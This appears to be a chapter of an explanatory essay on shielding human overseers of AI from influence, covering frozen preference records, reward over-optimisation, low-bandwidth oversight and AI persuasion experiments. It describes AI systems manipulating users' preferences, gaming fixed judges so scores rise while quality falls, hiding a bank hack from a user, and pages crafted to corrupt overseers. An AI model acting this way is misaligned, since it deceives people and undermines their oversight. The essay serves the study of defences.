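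The court has to pay for a sequestered jury's rooms, meals and guards, and the jurors lose months of ordinary life. Isolation may also affect the verdict it is supposed to protect, since a juror desperate to go home has a reason to agree with the majority. For these reasons, courts rarely sequester juries, and do so less and less. In most trials that last more than a day, jurors go home at night with an instruction not to follow news about the case or discuss it. Courts therefore rely on jurors to avoid the material themselves, which is at least easier than disregarding it afterwards.

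During Derek Chauvin's 2021 trial for the murder of George Floyd, jurors slept at home while they heard the evidence. Escorts took them between a secure car park and the courthouse, and the court isolated them fully only once they began to deliberate. A review panel could easily do something similar by banning contact with suppliers from the day it receives the files and keeping its members together and offline on the afternoon they vote.

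## Judging by a frozen record of the evaluator's preferences

A court can keep jurors away from the news for a few weeks, but a hospital can't keep its staff away from an AI assistant they use every day. But if the hospital had recorded what its staff cared about before the assistant arrived, it could judge new cases by that record instead of by their present preferences.

A frozen snapshot of the evaluator's preferences has to produce verdicts on cases that nobody had thought of when it was made, whereas a sealed scoring sheet preserves an earlier standard only for a decision its drafters had in mind. How well the snapshot handles new cases depends partly on the form of the record.

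### Three forms of snapshot

The simplest frozen record is a written directive. Before the assistant arrives, the panel might write that it will never accept software that gives more than four dangerous doses in 1,000 prescriptions, however much time it saves. Years later, somebody applies the directive to a new product. It settles the cases it mentions, but gives no guidance on software that gets every dose right while discouraging doctors from talking to patients. The person applying it also has to interpret "dangerous", and may do so more loosely than the panel did.

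A file of past judgments can be used like court precedent, with each new case getting the same verdict as the most similar old one. Suppose a hospital panel once accepted a product that scored 8 for safety and 6 for usefulness, and refused one that scored 7 and 5. A new product scores 8 and 5, so it differs from the accepted product by one point of usefulness and from the refused one by one point of safety. If safety has a weight of 0.7 and usefulness 0.3, those distances are 0.3 and 0.7, and the new product passes because it is closer to the accepted one. But a reader who now gives safety 0.4 and usefulness 0.6 gets distances of 0.6 and 0.4, and refuses the product using the same file. The hospital therefore has to freeze the rule for comparing cases along with the cases.

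The third form is a trained model of the evaluator, such as a reward model. AI developers train a reward model on an evaluator's past choices, usually between two answers to the same request, until it gives the preferred answer the higher score. It can then score answers the evaluator has never seen, so developers use it in place of the evaluator when training other AI models.

In the standard version, which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe, the gap between two scores gives the probability that the evaluator would prefer one answer to the other:

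P(prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a one-point lead means 73%, and a three-point lead means 95%. To get a yes or a no, the hospital needs a product to compare against. It could choose one that the panel only just accepted, and pass anything the model predicts the panel would have preferred to it.

Researchers also build simulated evaluators, known as digital twins, by giving a language model a person's interviews or survey answers and telling it to respond as that person would.

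### When an AI system can change the preferences it serves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formally analyzed what can happen when an AI system pursues a person's recorded preferences and can also change that person. At each step the world is in some state, the person has preferences θ, and the AI takes an action that may alter both. A function R_θ scores the step, so the same event can score well under one θ and badly under another. Their θ is broader than a judge's standard, because it covers everything that affects how a person evaluates an action, including beliefs and emotions.

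An AI system that tries to earn the highest total score needs to know which θ to use at each step. Two natural choices are the person's preferences at that moment and the person's preferences at the start:

Real-time reward = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

Initial reward = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₀(step 1) + R_θ₀(step 2) + …

Initial reward formalises the frozen snapshot. Carroll and colleagues compare it to training a reward model once and then optimising an AI system against that model. Real-time reward resembles a recommender system that learns from people's clicks as they come in.

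Their main example is a man called Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the AI either shows him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Showing him the content scores −100 while he is a sceptic and +100 once he believes. If doing nothing scores 0, these are the totals for an AI that shows him the content at every step:

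| Number of steps | Scored by Bob's preferences at each step | Scored by a snapshot taken before the influence | Scored by a snapshot taken after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |

If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that time, influencing him scores the same as leaving him alone over two steps and higher over any longer period. An AI that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have objected at the start. Scoring every step by a snapshot of his preferences taken before he is influenced removes that incentive however far ahead the AI plans, which is the best argument for the safeguard. If the snapshot is taken after he is influenced, however, influencing him scores higher from the first step.

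### Three ways a snapshot can fail

Suppose the record was made while Bob was a believer, and a chance event later makes him a sceptic again. An AI that follows only the record will try to convert him back, which is an example of lock-in. Carroll and colleagues give the more realistic example of a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would encourage those habits even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

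Updating the record from time to time may not fix the problem. By the time anyone asks Bob again, the AI has made him a believer, so he truthfully asks for more conspiracy content and the new record matches the old one.

A snapshot can also give an AI a reason to move people away from the preferences it records. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, and living as one makes him dislike it. A record of overseers' preferences could have the same effect. Suppose engineers say at first that they want to read every line an AI agent writes. The agent sends them every line, and after six months they are so tired of reading code that they approve it without checking it.

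Third, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad by the later person's standards. Once Derek is a poet, each further step scores −10 by his new preferences, but an AI that optimises the initial record ignores that score and would act the same way if it were −10,000. Carroll and colleagues accept that people's current preferences are also an unreliable guide, but they think it matters if an AI keeps someone miserable for a goal that person has given up.

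These failures can occur only if an AI tries to satisfy the recorded preferences and can also affect the person they came from. A hospital avoids most of them if it uses a snapshot of a panel's preferences only to judge finished software, but not if an assistant trained to score well on those old preferences also writes the panel's briefings.

The mathematics also can't show whether the influence was bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make it look desirable. The official who met benefit claimants might have rated the idea of such meetings −100 beforehand and +100 afterwards. Distinguishing Bob's case from the official's requires a view about which changes are legitimate, which can't be inferred from when the preferences were recorded.

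### Eight objectives and their weaknesses

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI system could pursue when preferences change:

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Can reward changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so successful influence pays at once |
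| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Lock-in, and possible misery for the later person |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would probably have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, provided the AI leaves their natural course unchanged | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |
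| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the poet's problem remains |
| ParetoUD | All sets the person could come to have | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |

Carroll and colleagues devised the last objective, which lets an AI act only if the result is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that meet this condition, the AI picks one that can't be improved under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another. This objective doesn't require deciding which influence is legitimate, but it leaves the AI little room to act where preferences conflict. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies, because the sceptic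 objects to any conspiracy content.

They conclude that every objective either risks causing unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Because their examples are deliberately simple, they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. They also assume that the designer knows everyone's preferences and how those preferences change. Real designers know much less, but even perfect information about people would not remove the difficulty.

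Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do so. Kanwal and Tran respond to the same problem by proposing that designers govern how preferences change instead of choosing one set to satisfy. Their proposal still faces the disputes about baselines and limits described earlier, but it avoids treating a record as authoritative because of its date.

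### Whether an earlier self may bind a later one

Anyone who defends judging by a snapshot has to explain why an evaluator's old preferences should prevail over the new ones. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) recounts Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist who fears that wealth will corrupt him, and so thinks his current preferences should prevail over his later ones. He signs a document that will give his land to the peasants once he inherits it, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he asks, and when he does ask in middle age, she refuses.

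Parfit thinks she is right. On his account, a person's identity over time consists of connections such as memories, intentions and traits of character, which can be strong or weak. If they have weakened enough, the man who asks is a different self from the man she made the promise to, and only that earlier self could have released her.

Beck replies that this argument undermines itself. If one self can't cancel a promise made to another, it also can't give away another's land, which is what the young Russian tried to do. Beck adds that the wife has lived through the same twenty years. She may be a new self too, no longer bound by her promise or even by her marriage vows.

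A panel member's old preferences raise the same problem. The member of five years ago has no obvious right to decide for the present one if they are different selves, and if they are the same self, people are normally free to change their minds. But panel members are deciding on the hospital's behalf, not disposing of their own property, and the hospital may tell them which standard to apply. That is a better basis for a snapshot's authority, but the hospital then can't defend the snapshot as simply respecting what its evaluators want.

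This question arises in medicine with advance directives, in which people say how doctors should treat them if they lose the ability to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual order of priority. Doctors and relatives follow the directive if there is one. Otherwise they use the patient's past decisions and values to work out what the patient would have wanted. If they can't, they do what is best for the patient in general terms.

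The hard case is a person who wrote in an advance directive that they would rather die than live with dementia, and who now has dementia and enjoys gardening and music. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thinks the directive should usually be followed, because people are entitled to shape their lives by their own values, including how their lives end. He finds this a better reason for respecting people's choices than the idea that they know their own interests best. That idea would give a directive little weight, since healthy people are poor judges of a life they have never lived.

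Dworkin tests this with a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while in his right mind, doctors should give him the blood, because he has made a new decision. If he begs after an accident has deranged him, they should withhold it, because he can no longer make the kind of decision that would cancel the old one.

In *Dworkin on Dementia*, the law professor Rebecca Dresser (1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Dresser (2018) gives two reasons in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*. The first is that people tend to overestimate how much illness will harm their well-being, and many patients adapt to a life they once dreaded. The second is that patients may have forgotten the values behind the directive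 and now show different preferences. Dresser has also argued that a decision made today can affect only the patient's present and future, so serving past interests is of no use.

Dworkin replies that some interests outlast a person's awareness of them. A sailor who loved a wooden boat has an interest in its preservation even after death. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between the two, arguing that patients who still value things, such as their family ties, keep their authority even if they are too confused to act on those values without help.

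Dworkin's argument gives less support to using a snapshot of an overseer's preferences than it might seem to. A panel member who has spent a year with a persuasive assistant isn't deranged. By Dworkin's reasoning, that member's new preferences are a fresh decision and cancel the old record. To disregard them as it would the deranged patient's pleas, the hospital would have to show that the assistant had damaged the member's ability to judge, which is hard to establish with tests of legitimate change.

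Dresser's argument transfers more easily. A panel that wrote its directive before using any prescribing software was predicting what it would care about in a situation it had never been in. But patients live with the results of ignoring a directive, while an overseer's mistakes mostly affect other people, so an institution has more reason than a patient's family to prefer a cautious old record.

### How well simulated evaluators match real people

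This assumes the snapshot is accurate. A directive at least contains the evaluator's own words, while a trained model has to predict what the evaluator would have decided.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours, and participants also completed surveys, economic games and experiments. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the study's early result as a relative accuracy of 85%, meaning that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

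Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. These are the results for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

| Source of the predicted answer | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| The group's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation based on demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation based on interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
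| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The simulation based on interviews and surveys now has a relative accuracy of about 92%, because it matches 72.8% of people's answers and people match their own 79.5% of the time. That figure overstates how well the simulation does, since giving everyone the most common answer already matches 59.3%. From that baseline, the simulation covers about two thirds of the distance to people's own consistency. It still improves on demographics, which added almost nothing.

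The interviews and surveys didn't help the simulations predict choices in the economic games, where people could keep real money or share it. The simulations' choices were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than predicting the group's average for everyone (0.28). People's own choices differed by 0.21 after two weeks. The simulations' choices were closer than the participants' to those that would earn the most money. An evaluator who sounds principled in an interview may weigh the downsides differently in a real decision, and the simulation could easily miss that.

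In the five experiments, which changed some feature of a situation to see how people reacted, the simulations typically overstated the effect about fivefold. A simulated evaluator's judgment still depends on how someone describes the case. If it exaggerates the effect of that description, it may be easier to sway than the person it replaces, even with its record unaltered. Five experiments are too few to establish this, and none was designed to persuade an overseer.

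Peng and colleagues ran a harder test. They used twins that drew on each person's answers to more than 500 questions, and invited the same people to 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the twins scored 0.748. A language model given only demographics scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20, compared with 0.15 using demographics alone, so the extra data helped slightly in telling people apart.

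More data about each person doesn't seem to fix this by itself. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that twins from the same dataset had an accuracy of 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. A few facts about a person also predicted the twin's answers better than the person's own, which suggests that the twins were answering partly as a type of person.

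The two lines of research disagree less than their headline figures suggest. The interviews by Park and colleagues contained explicit answers to about one in ten survey questions, and some basis for inferring answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new material, which is closer to what a frozen evaluator would face. Better models also account for some of the difference, since Park and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o reduced some distortions less than Opus 5.5 did.

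All these tests concern survey answers and short experiments with the general public. Professional verdicts may be easier to predict, because reviewers explain their reasons and follow shared rules, or harder, because the cases that need a panel are often unusual. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks mostly measure how well twins predict answers, not how much they reduce the need to ask people.

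### What happens when a system trains against a fixed judge

A snapshot that usually matches its evaluator's judgments may still fail on proposals chosen to get past it. Suppose it wrongly passes 2% of bad proposals. If an AI system searches for a mistake by producing 100 versions of a bad proposal, and the snapshot's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, even though the error rate for each version is still 2%.

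Training does this on a much larger scale. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes how the model's score keeps rising while true quality improves at first and then gets worse, a pattern Gao and colleagues studied in reward models in 2023.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the pattern in a newer kind of training, in which an AI judge scores answers against a fixed list of criteria. They trained small models on medical and science questions. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge both graded the models' answers to a separate set of questions. In the main medical run, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge rose to 72%. In the science run, the score from the stronger judge fell more than 21 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600.

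Yang and colleagues treat the stronger judge as their best estimate of quality, not as the truth. But strictness alone would not explain why it marked later answers down while the training judge marked them up, because a stricter judge would have given lower marks throughout.

Training a model against an imperfect score can do large damage. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal model trained this way. On 320 test questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon, so someone judging by appearance would have thought the model had improved.

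A judge's errors can cause a decline when they favour particular behaviour, such as length or a confident tone. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a judge giving every answer exactly five points too many still ranks them correctly, so picking the answer it scores highest does no harm.

Accuracy tests may not reveal those errors in advance. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before they score and that did better than simpler ones on validation tests. The advantage shrank and often reversed once developers trained other models against them. A hospital that checks a simulated panel against a hundred old verdicts would learn how the panel handles ordinary cases, but little about how it handles cases designed to exploit it.

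Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by randomly leaving out 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick worked every time. In the science run, this reduced the fall from the peak from 21.5 points to 18.0 and 16.4, respectively. A panel could similarly rotate several snapshots, but most of the decline would probably remain.

Another remedy is to collect new judgments on the trained model's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of this. Over-optimisation fell, but the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Retraining on the judgments from every round worked much better than using only the newest.

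Their experiment replaced human evaluators with a larger reward model whose preferences never changed. Real evaluators' preferences may change between rounds, perhaps because of the system they are judging. New judgments correct the snapshot's mistakes about unfamiliar cases, but may also bring in the influence the snapshot was supposed to keep out. Keeping the old judgments slows that influence, because after four equal rounds the latest round supplies only a quarter of the data.

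### Date, expiry, reopening and use

A snapshot should be taken before the exposure its designers are worried about. Otherwise it may preserve the influence, as Bob's later record did. But the earlier it is taken, the less the evaluators know about the cases they will face. For example, evaluators who had never used prescribing software could not have recorded a preference for explanations that a nurse can check.

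The day on which an evaluator's preferences are recorded also matters. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that hunger, arousal and scarcity change how impatient people are and how they judge risk. People also often plan to wait for a larger reward, then want the smaller one once they can have it. A hospital could reduce this noise by recording its evaluators' preferences on several days and repeating some questions.

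The direct cost is modest. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. A simulation that used only a fifth of the interview matched 67.1% of survey answers, compared with 69.4% for one that used the full interview. Specialists' time costs more, and the hospital has to pay for it before knowing whether the record will be needed.

An expiry date limits lock-in. According to oesterreich.gv.at's *Living will*, a directive in Austria lapses after eight years, or sooner if the patient chose a shorter period. Renewing it requires a medical consultation and restarts the eight-year period. If the patient can no longer make decisions, the directive stays binding after its expiry date.

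Each renewal gives suppliers an opportunity to influence the overseers. A supplier only has to win the panel over by the renewal date, and the new record will then protect its gains. A longer term between renewals gives suppliers fewer opportunities, but it also makes the panel wait longer to apply what it has honestly learned. The Austrian exception would be risky in a hospital, because anyone who liked the old standard could keep it in force by claiming that the assistant had captured the panel.

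Someone also needs the power to reopen the record before it expires, or the hospital will have to keep any mistake in it until the term ends. But if the evaluators can reopen it whenever they like, a panel that has been persuaded will replace the old standard.

In English law, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets people withdraw an advance refusal of treatment while they have the capacity to do so. The refusal also becomes invalid if they do something clearly inconsistent with it, and the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a former Jehovah's Witness. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When is an advance decision to refuse treatment not binding?* notes that the Act is ambiguous about actions people take after losing capacity. A hospital would face a similar question if panel members kept overriding their record after a year with the assistant. This could mean either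 that the record was out of date or that the assistant had changed them.

As with departures from sealed criteria, the hospital could require an unexposed colleague to approve any change. The colleague could check whether the change depends on a new fact or a new experience, and keep both versions on file. This takes time and gives the colleague considerable power over the standard.

Finally, the hospital has to decide whether to treat the snapshot as decisive or only as a warning of a possible problem. Dworkin describes a similar choice for advance directives. One can treat a past decision as binding, or as evidence of what someone wants now and set it aside if better evidence appears. English law treats a valid advance refusal of treatment as binding. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *University Hospitals Birmingham v PW* (2022), the judge explains that doctors must respect such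 a refusal even if the patient may well die as a result.

A binding snapshot protects the verdict even when the whole panel has changed its mind. But every error in the snapshot becomes an error in the verdict, and a supplier can train against a fixed target. Today's simulated evaluators may not be accurate or robust enough for this role. A short directive on a few clear points, such as the limit on dangerous doses, is better suited to binding use.

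When the snapshot is used as an alarm, it gives its own verdict on each case, and a disagreement with the panel triggers a review. The panel can still learn, but there may be many false alarms. In the survey by Park and colleagues, the simulations mispredicted 27.2% of answers. At that rate, 200 verdicts would produce about 54 alarms without any new influence. Even the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier would have produced about 41. Yes-or-no verdicts may well be more stable than survey answers, but one disagreement would still be weak evidence of influence. A run of disagreements in the same direction, beginning soon after the assistant was introduced, would be much stronger evidence.

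For approvals that are hard to reverse, the hospital could require both the panel and the snapshot to accept the product. This resembles the ParetoUD objective, reduced to two sets of preferences. If each wrongly rejects 10% of good products and their errors are independent, the hospital loses 19% of good products (1 − 0.9²). It also loses products that are good in ways the old record doesn't cover. Even if Supplier A's clear explanations persuaded every nurse on the wards, the snapshot would still reject the product for being slightly less safe than the one the panel accepted years before.

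## Limiting how much reaches the overseer and in what form

A cap on what the supplier can send is meant to stop it from winning over the panel, whereas a frozen snapshot can protect the verdict after the panel has been won over. For example, the hospital might accept one completed form instead of a letter, a film and a sales call.

### Counting the messages a source can choose from

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each added bit doubles the number of possible messages, because either answer can follow any earlier message. So *k* bits allow at most 2ᵏ messages, which is 1,024 for 10 bits and about a million for 20. A form with three boxes, each holding a digit from 0 to 9, gives a supplier 1,000 possible messages, so it carries just under 10 bits.

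The bit count has to include everything the supplier can vary and the panel can see. If the supplier may hand in the form on any of eight days and the panel knows which day, the date adds 3 bits.

Counting messages doesn't measure how strongly each one affects the judge. In Anthropic's trial with the analysts, a coin flip picked which side the agent would argue for in each decision. The flip carried only one bit, but after the agent had made its argument, the flip determined about seven in ten choices. A cap restricts which messages a source can choose, so it helps only if few of the permitted messages would do harm.

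### The chance that a menu contains a corrupting message

Suppose a fraction *p* of ordinary messages would corrupt a particular judge, meaning they would shift the judge's standard illegitimately. Someone other than the supplier draws *N* ordinary messages at random to make a menu, and the supplier may send any one of them. A hostile supplier that understands the judge will send a corrupting message if the menu has one, so the hospital needs to know how likely the menu is to contain at least one.

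Each message on the menu has a chance *p* of being corrupting. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so:

P(the menu contains a corrupting message) ≤ p + p + … + p = Np = 2ᵏp

If *p* is one in a million, the chance that a 10-bit menu contains a corrupting message is at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. A 20-bit menu has 1,048,576 messages, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. If the draws are independent, the actual chance is about 65%.

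The calculation fails if the supplier writes the 1,024 possible messages, because it could put its most persuasive sentence into all of them and the panel would read that sentence whichever message arrived. The hospital has to write the messages itself, and if its form uses the supplier's vocabulary, some of this protection is lost.

Nobody knows *p* either. To be 95% confident that it is below one in a million, testers would have to try about three million random messages without finding a corrupting one. With a 10-bit menu, they can instead test all 1,024 messages.

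The bound also covers only one message to a judge who has seen no earlier ones. Over 100 rounds of 10 bits, the supplier sends 1,000 bits and can choose among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations. Every message might be harmless alone while the sequence corrupts the judge, much as nine helpful answers can make an overseer less careful with the tenth. Even if messages never build on one another, choosing from a new set of possible messages in each of 100 rounds raises the bound from 0.1% to about 10%. A hospital that caps each message therefore also needs to cap the total or change judges between rounds.

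### Overseers who see only fragments

*Universality and security amplification*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, proposes a way to oversee AI that is built around small sets of inputs. Many copies of one careful overseer work as a team and communicate by text. Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an overseer stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the team's work. Adding copies doesn't protect the team, because an argument that convinces one copy will convince the others.

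Christiano's solution is to reduce what each copy of the overseer reads. An overseer who gets a large question splits it into parts and passes them to other copies, who may split them again. Overseers can also pass on material without reading it, for example by asking "when did [a] happen?" without opening whatever [a] stands for. Splitting stops at questions too simple to break down further. If all of those are simpler than the simplest possible attack, no overseer reads an attack, and the team is harder to corrupt than any of its members.

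To make "simpler" precise, Christiano imagines someone picking questions at random by any method that isn't malicious. If µ(Q) is the probability of picking question Q, its complexity is:

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

A question that turns up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits. "When did [a] happen?" comes up when someone asks whether [a] caused the Great Depression, whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu, and many other questions. It is therefore more common, and less complex, than any of the questions that lead to it. If each question has 16 parts, each part has to discard about 5 bits of information about the original for this to work. Christiano doesn't think this definition of complexity is the right one and expects others to improve on it.

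A team could then search for attacks among the simple questions. Christiano estimates that one person generating a question every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce 2 million. People who look in promising places might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so he thinks it would be easy to test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack. He would feel fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and doesn't know where in between attacks would appear.

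William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, calls this low-bandwidth oversight and works out how little an overseer would be able to see:

| Form of the input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
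| An image in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

These limits correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the menu bound fails at 20 bits, so Christiano must expect attacks on a well-briefed overseer to be much rarer than that. He presents this as an intuition that a search could test.

Saunders also points out that if there are finitely many possible inputs, someone could record the overseer's answer to each one in a lookup table and replace the overseer with the table. So a team of low-bandwidth overseers could only do tasks that a team of lookup tables could do. Such a table would also fix the overseer's standard as it was when the answers were recorded, with the same risk of lock-in.

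Splitting a task can go wrong even if nobody attacks. For example, one overseer might work out what a user values while another works out which action would best serve those values. Both questions look harmless, but the team may end up pursuing a rough approximation of the user's values without ever checking with the user. Christiano thinks overseers would have to understand this danger to avoid it, and that good sense alone wouldn't be enough.

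### Skills that need the whole input

Wei Dai illustrates his objection to the proposal with the example of a translator. Someone who has read thousands of French sentences can translate a new one without being able to explain how, but the skill works only on whole sentences. If ten people each see two words of the sentence, none of them can use that skill. Christiano accepts this loss and writes that, after enough splitting, the team might know no French at all and be left with advice such as consulting a dictionary. He hopes it could still learn to make good use of outside help, including human translators.

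In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai argues that the team would also lose the skills that make an overseer trustworthy. People draw on knowledge they can't put into words when they interpret an ambiguous request, or balance what someone asked for against what that person would want. Overseers who see only fragments would read requests too literally, often without noticing the ambiguity. Learning from outside experts raises the same problem, because large inputs might corrupt the experts and small ones wouldn't draw out everything they know.

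Christiano replied that such a system could make mistakes without turning against its user. Dai's example was an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks a bank, unaware that its user would object. Christiano considers this a failure of competence and thinks a good enough system could probably avoid it. He thinks it would be a worse kind of failure if the AI hid the hack because it knew the user would correct it.

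Some tasks can still be done when they are split up. Saunders quotes Christiano's account of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One debater says the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then says that two lines meeting at 60 degrees mark off the left ear, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily.

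A disagreement about a picture can be settled by checking a single pixel, but whether a draft prescription is clear enough for a tired nurse depends on the whole draft. Dai's objection therefore seems stronger for judgments of quality than for questions of fact. Saunders became more nervous about the proposal after working through what low bandwidth requires.

### Whether one page can corrupt a judge in an hour

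At the rate implied by Saunders's figures, a 500-word page carries about 1,300 bits, which allows far too many possible pages for a team to test them all. Yet most pages are harmless, and researchers discussing Christiano's ideas online tried to base a safety argument on that.

The argument concerns a simulated person who works for one hour at a time, splitting a page of text into smaller questions for fresh copies. Almost none of the pages that could reach the system from the rest of the world would corrupt anyone's values within an hour. The person wouldn't deliberately turn a harmless page into a harmful one, since only someone already corrupted would want to. Votes among several copies would remove accidental errors. If these assumptions hold, then by induction no page inside the system corrupts anyone, however many steps the system takes. The argument looks sound for problems in the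 board game Go, because no Go problem changes anybody's values.

The researcher who proposed it conceded that a powerful reasoner elsewhere in the world could write a corrupting page. A critic replied that writing one might require much less, perhaps only a model of the reader and some fairly crude optimisation. That objection is stronger now that anyone can use a capable AI model to write the page and test versions of it on simulated readers.

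The critic also objected that errors could spread inside the system. The copies have to leave notes for one another, or the system could never do more than an hour's work. If one copy reaches a mistaken but compelling philosophical conclusion, it may pass the conclusion on. Voting removes errors that only a few copies make, but not errors the person is generally prone to.

Finally, the system's answers are released into the world and influence later questions. An attacker could submit many innocent-looking questions, use the answers to compose a corrupting page, and submit that page to the system. The proposer thought this was the biggest objection to the argument's structure and had no good response.

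A hospital panel has similar feedback loops. Members read the minutes of earlier meetings, so one member's mistake can become everyone's starting point. Suppliers read the panel's reasons for refusing a product and tailor their next proposal to them. Limiting the length of each proposal doesn't stop either loop.

### Expert debaters against an AI held to human speed

A large experiment has since tested a much looser cap on real readers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the June paper that Clark's newsletter quoted, compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered studies. The studies included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human or AI.

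In the first three studies, each conversation was about one of ten British policy positions and typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament and world championship debaters. The debaters chose their issues, prepared in advance, practised on real participants and could win bonuses of £1,000. The AI still moved attitudes 6.0 points further than the debaters did.

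In the second study, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what the AI would have said at key moments. Another group of participants talked to an AI restricted to the debaters' typical message length and speed. The last column shows how far each fell short of the unrestricted AI in the same study:

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Shortfall in points |
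|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | None |

Coaching didn't bring the debaters level with the unrestricted AI, but they tied with the restricted one. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to the amount of information it supplied. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted AI. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

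In the third study, the AI also beat even experienced professionals, outperforming 19 canvassers who had already held a median of about 10,000 conversations by 5.9 points. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

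Much of the effect on attitudes wore off. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three studies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no lasting effect on donations. But an overseer who votes a few hours after reading a report does so while the effect is near its strongest.

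### What the experiment says about caps

Most of the AI's effect remained under the restriction. In the first two studies, the unrestricted AI moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points compared with a neutral conversation. Subtracting the 4.2-point reduction from the restriction leaves nearly 10 points, or about 70% of the original effect. An AI that a hospital limited to short, slow messages would still be as persuasive to its panel as a coached champion debater.

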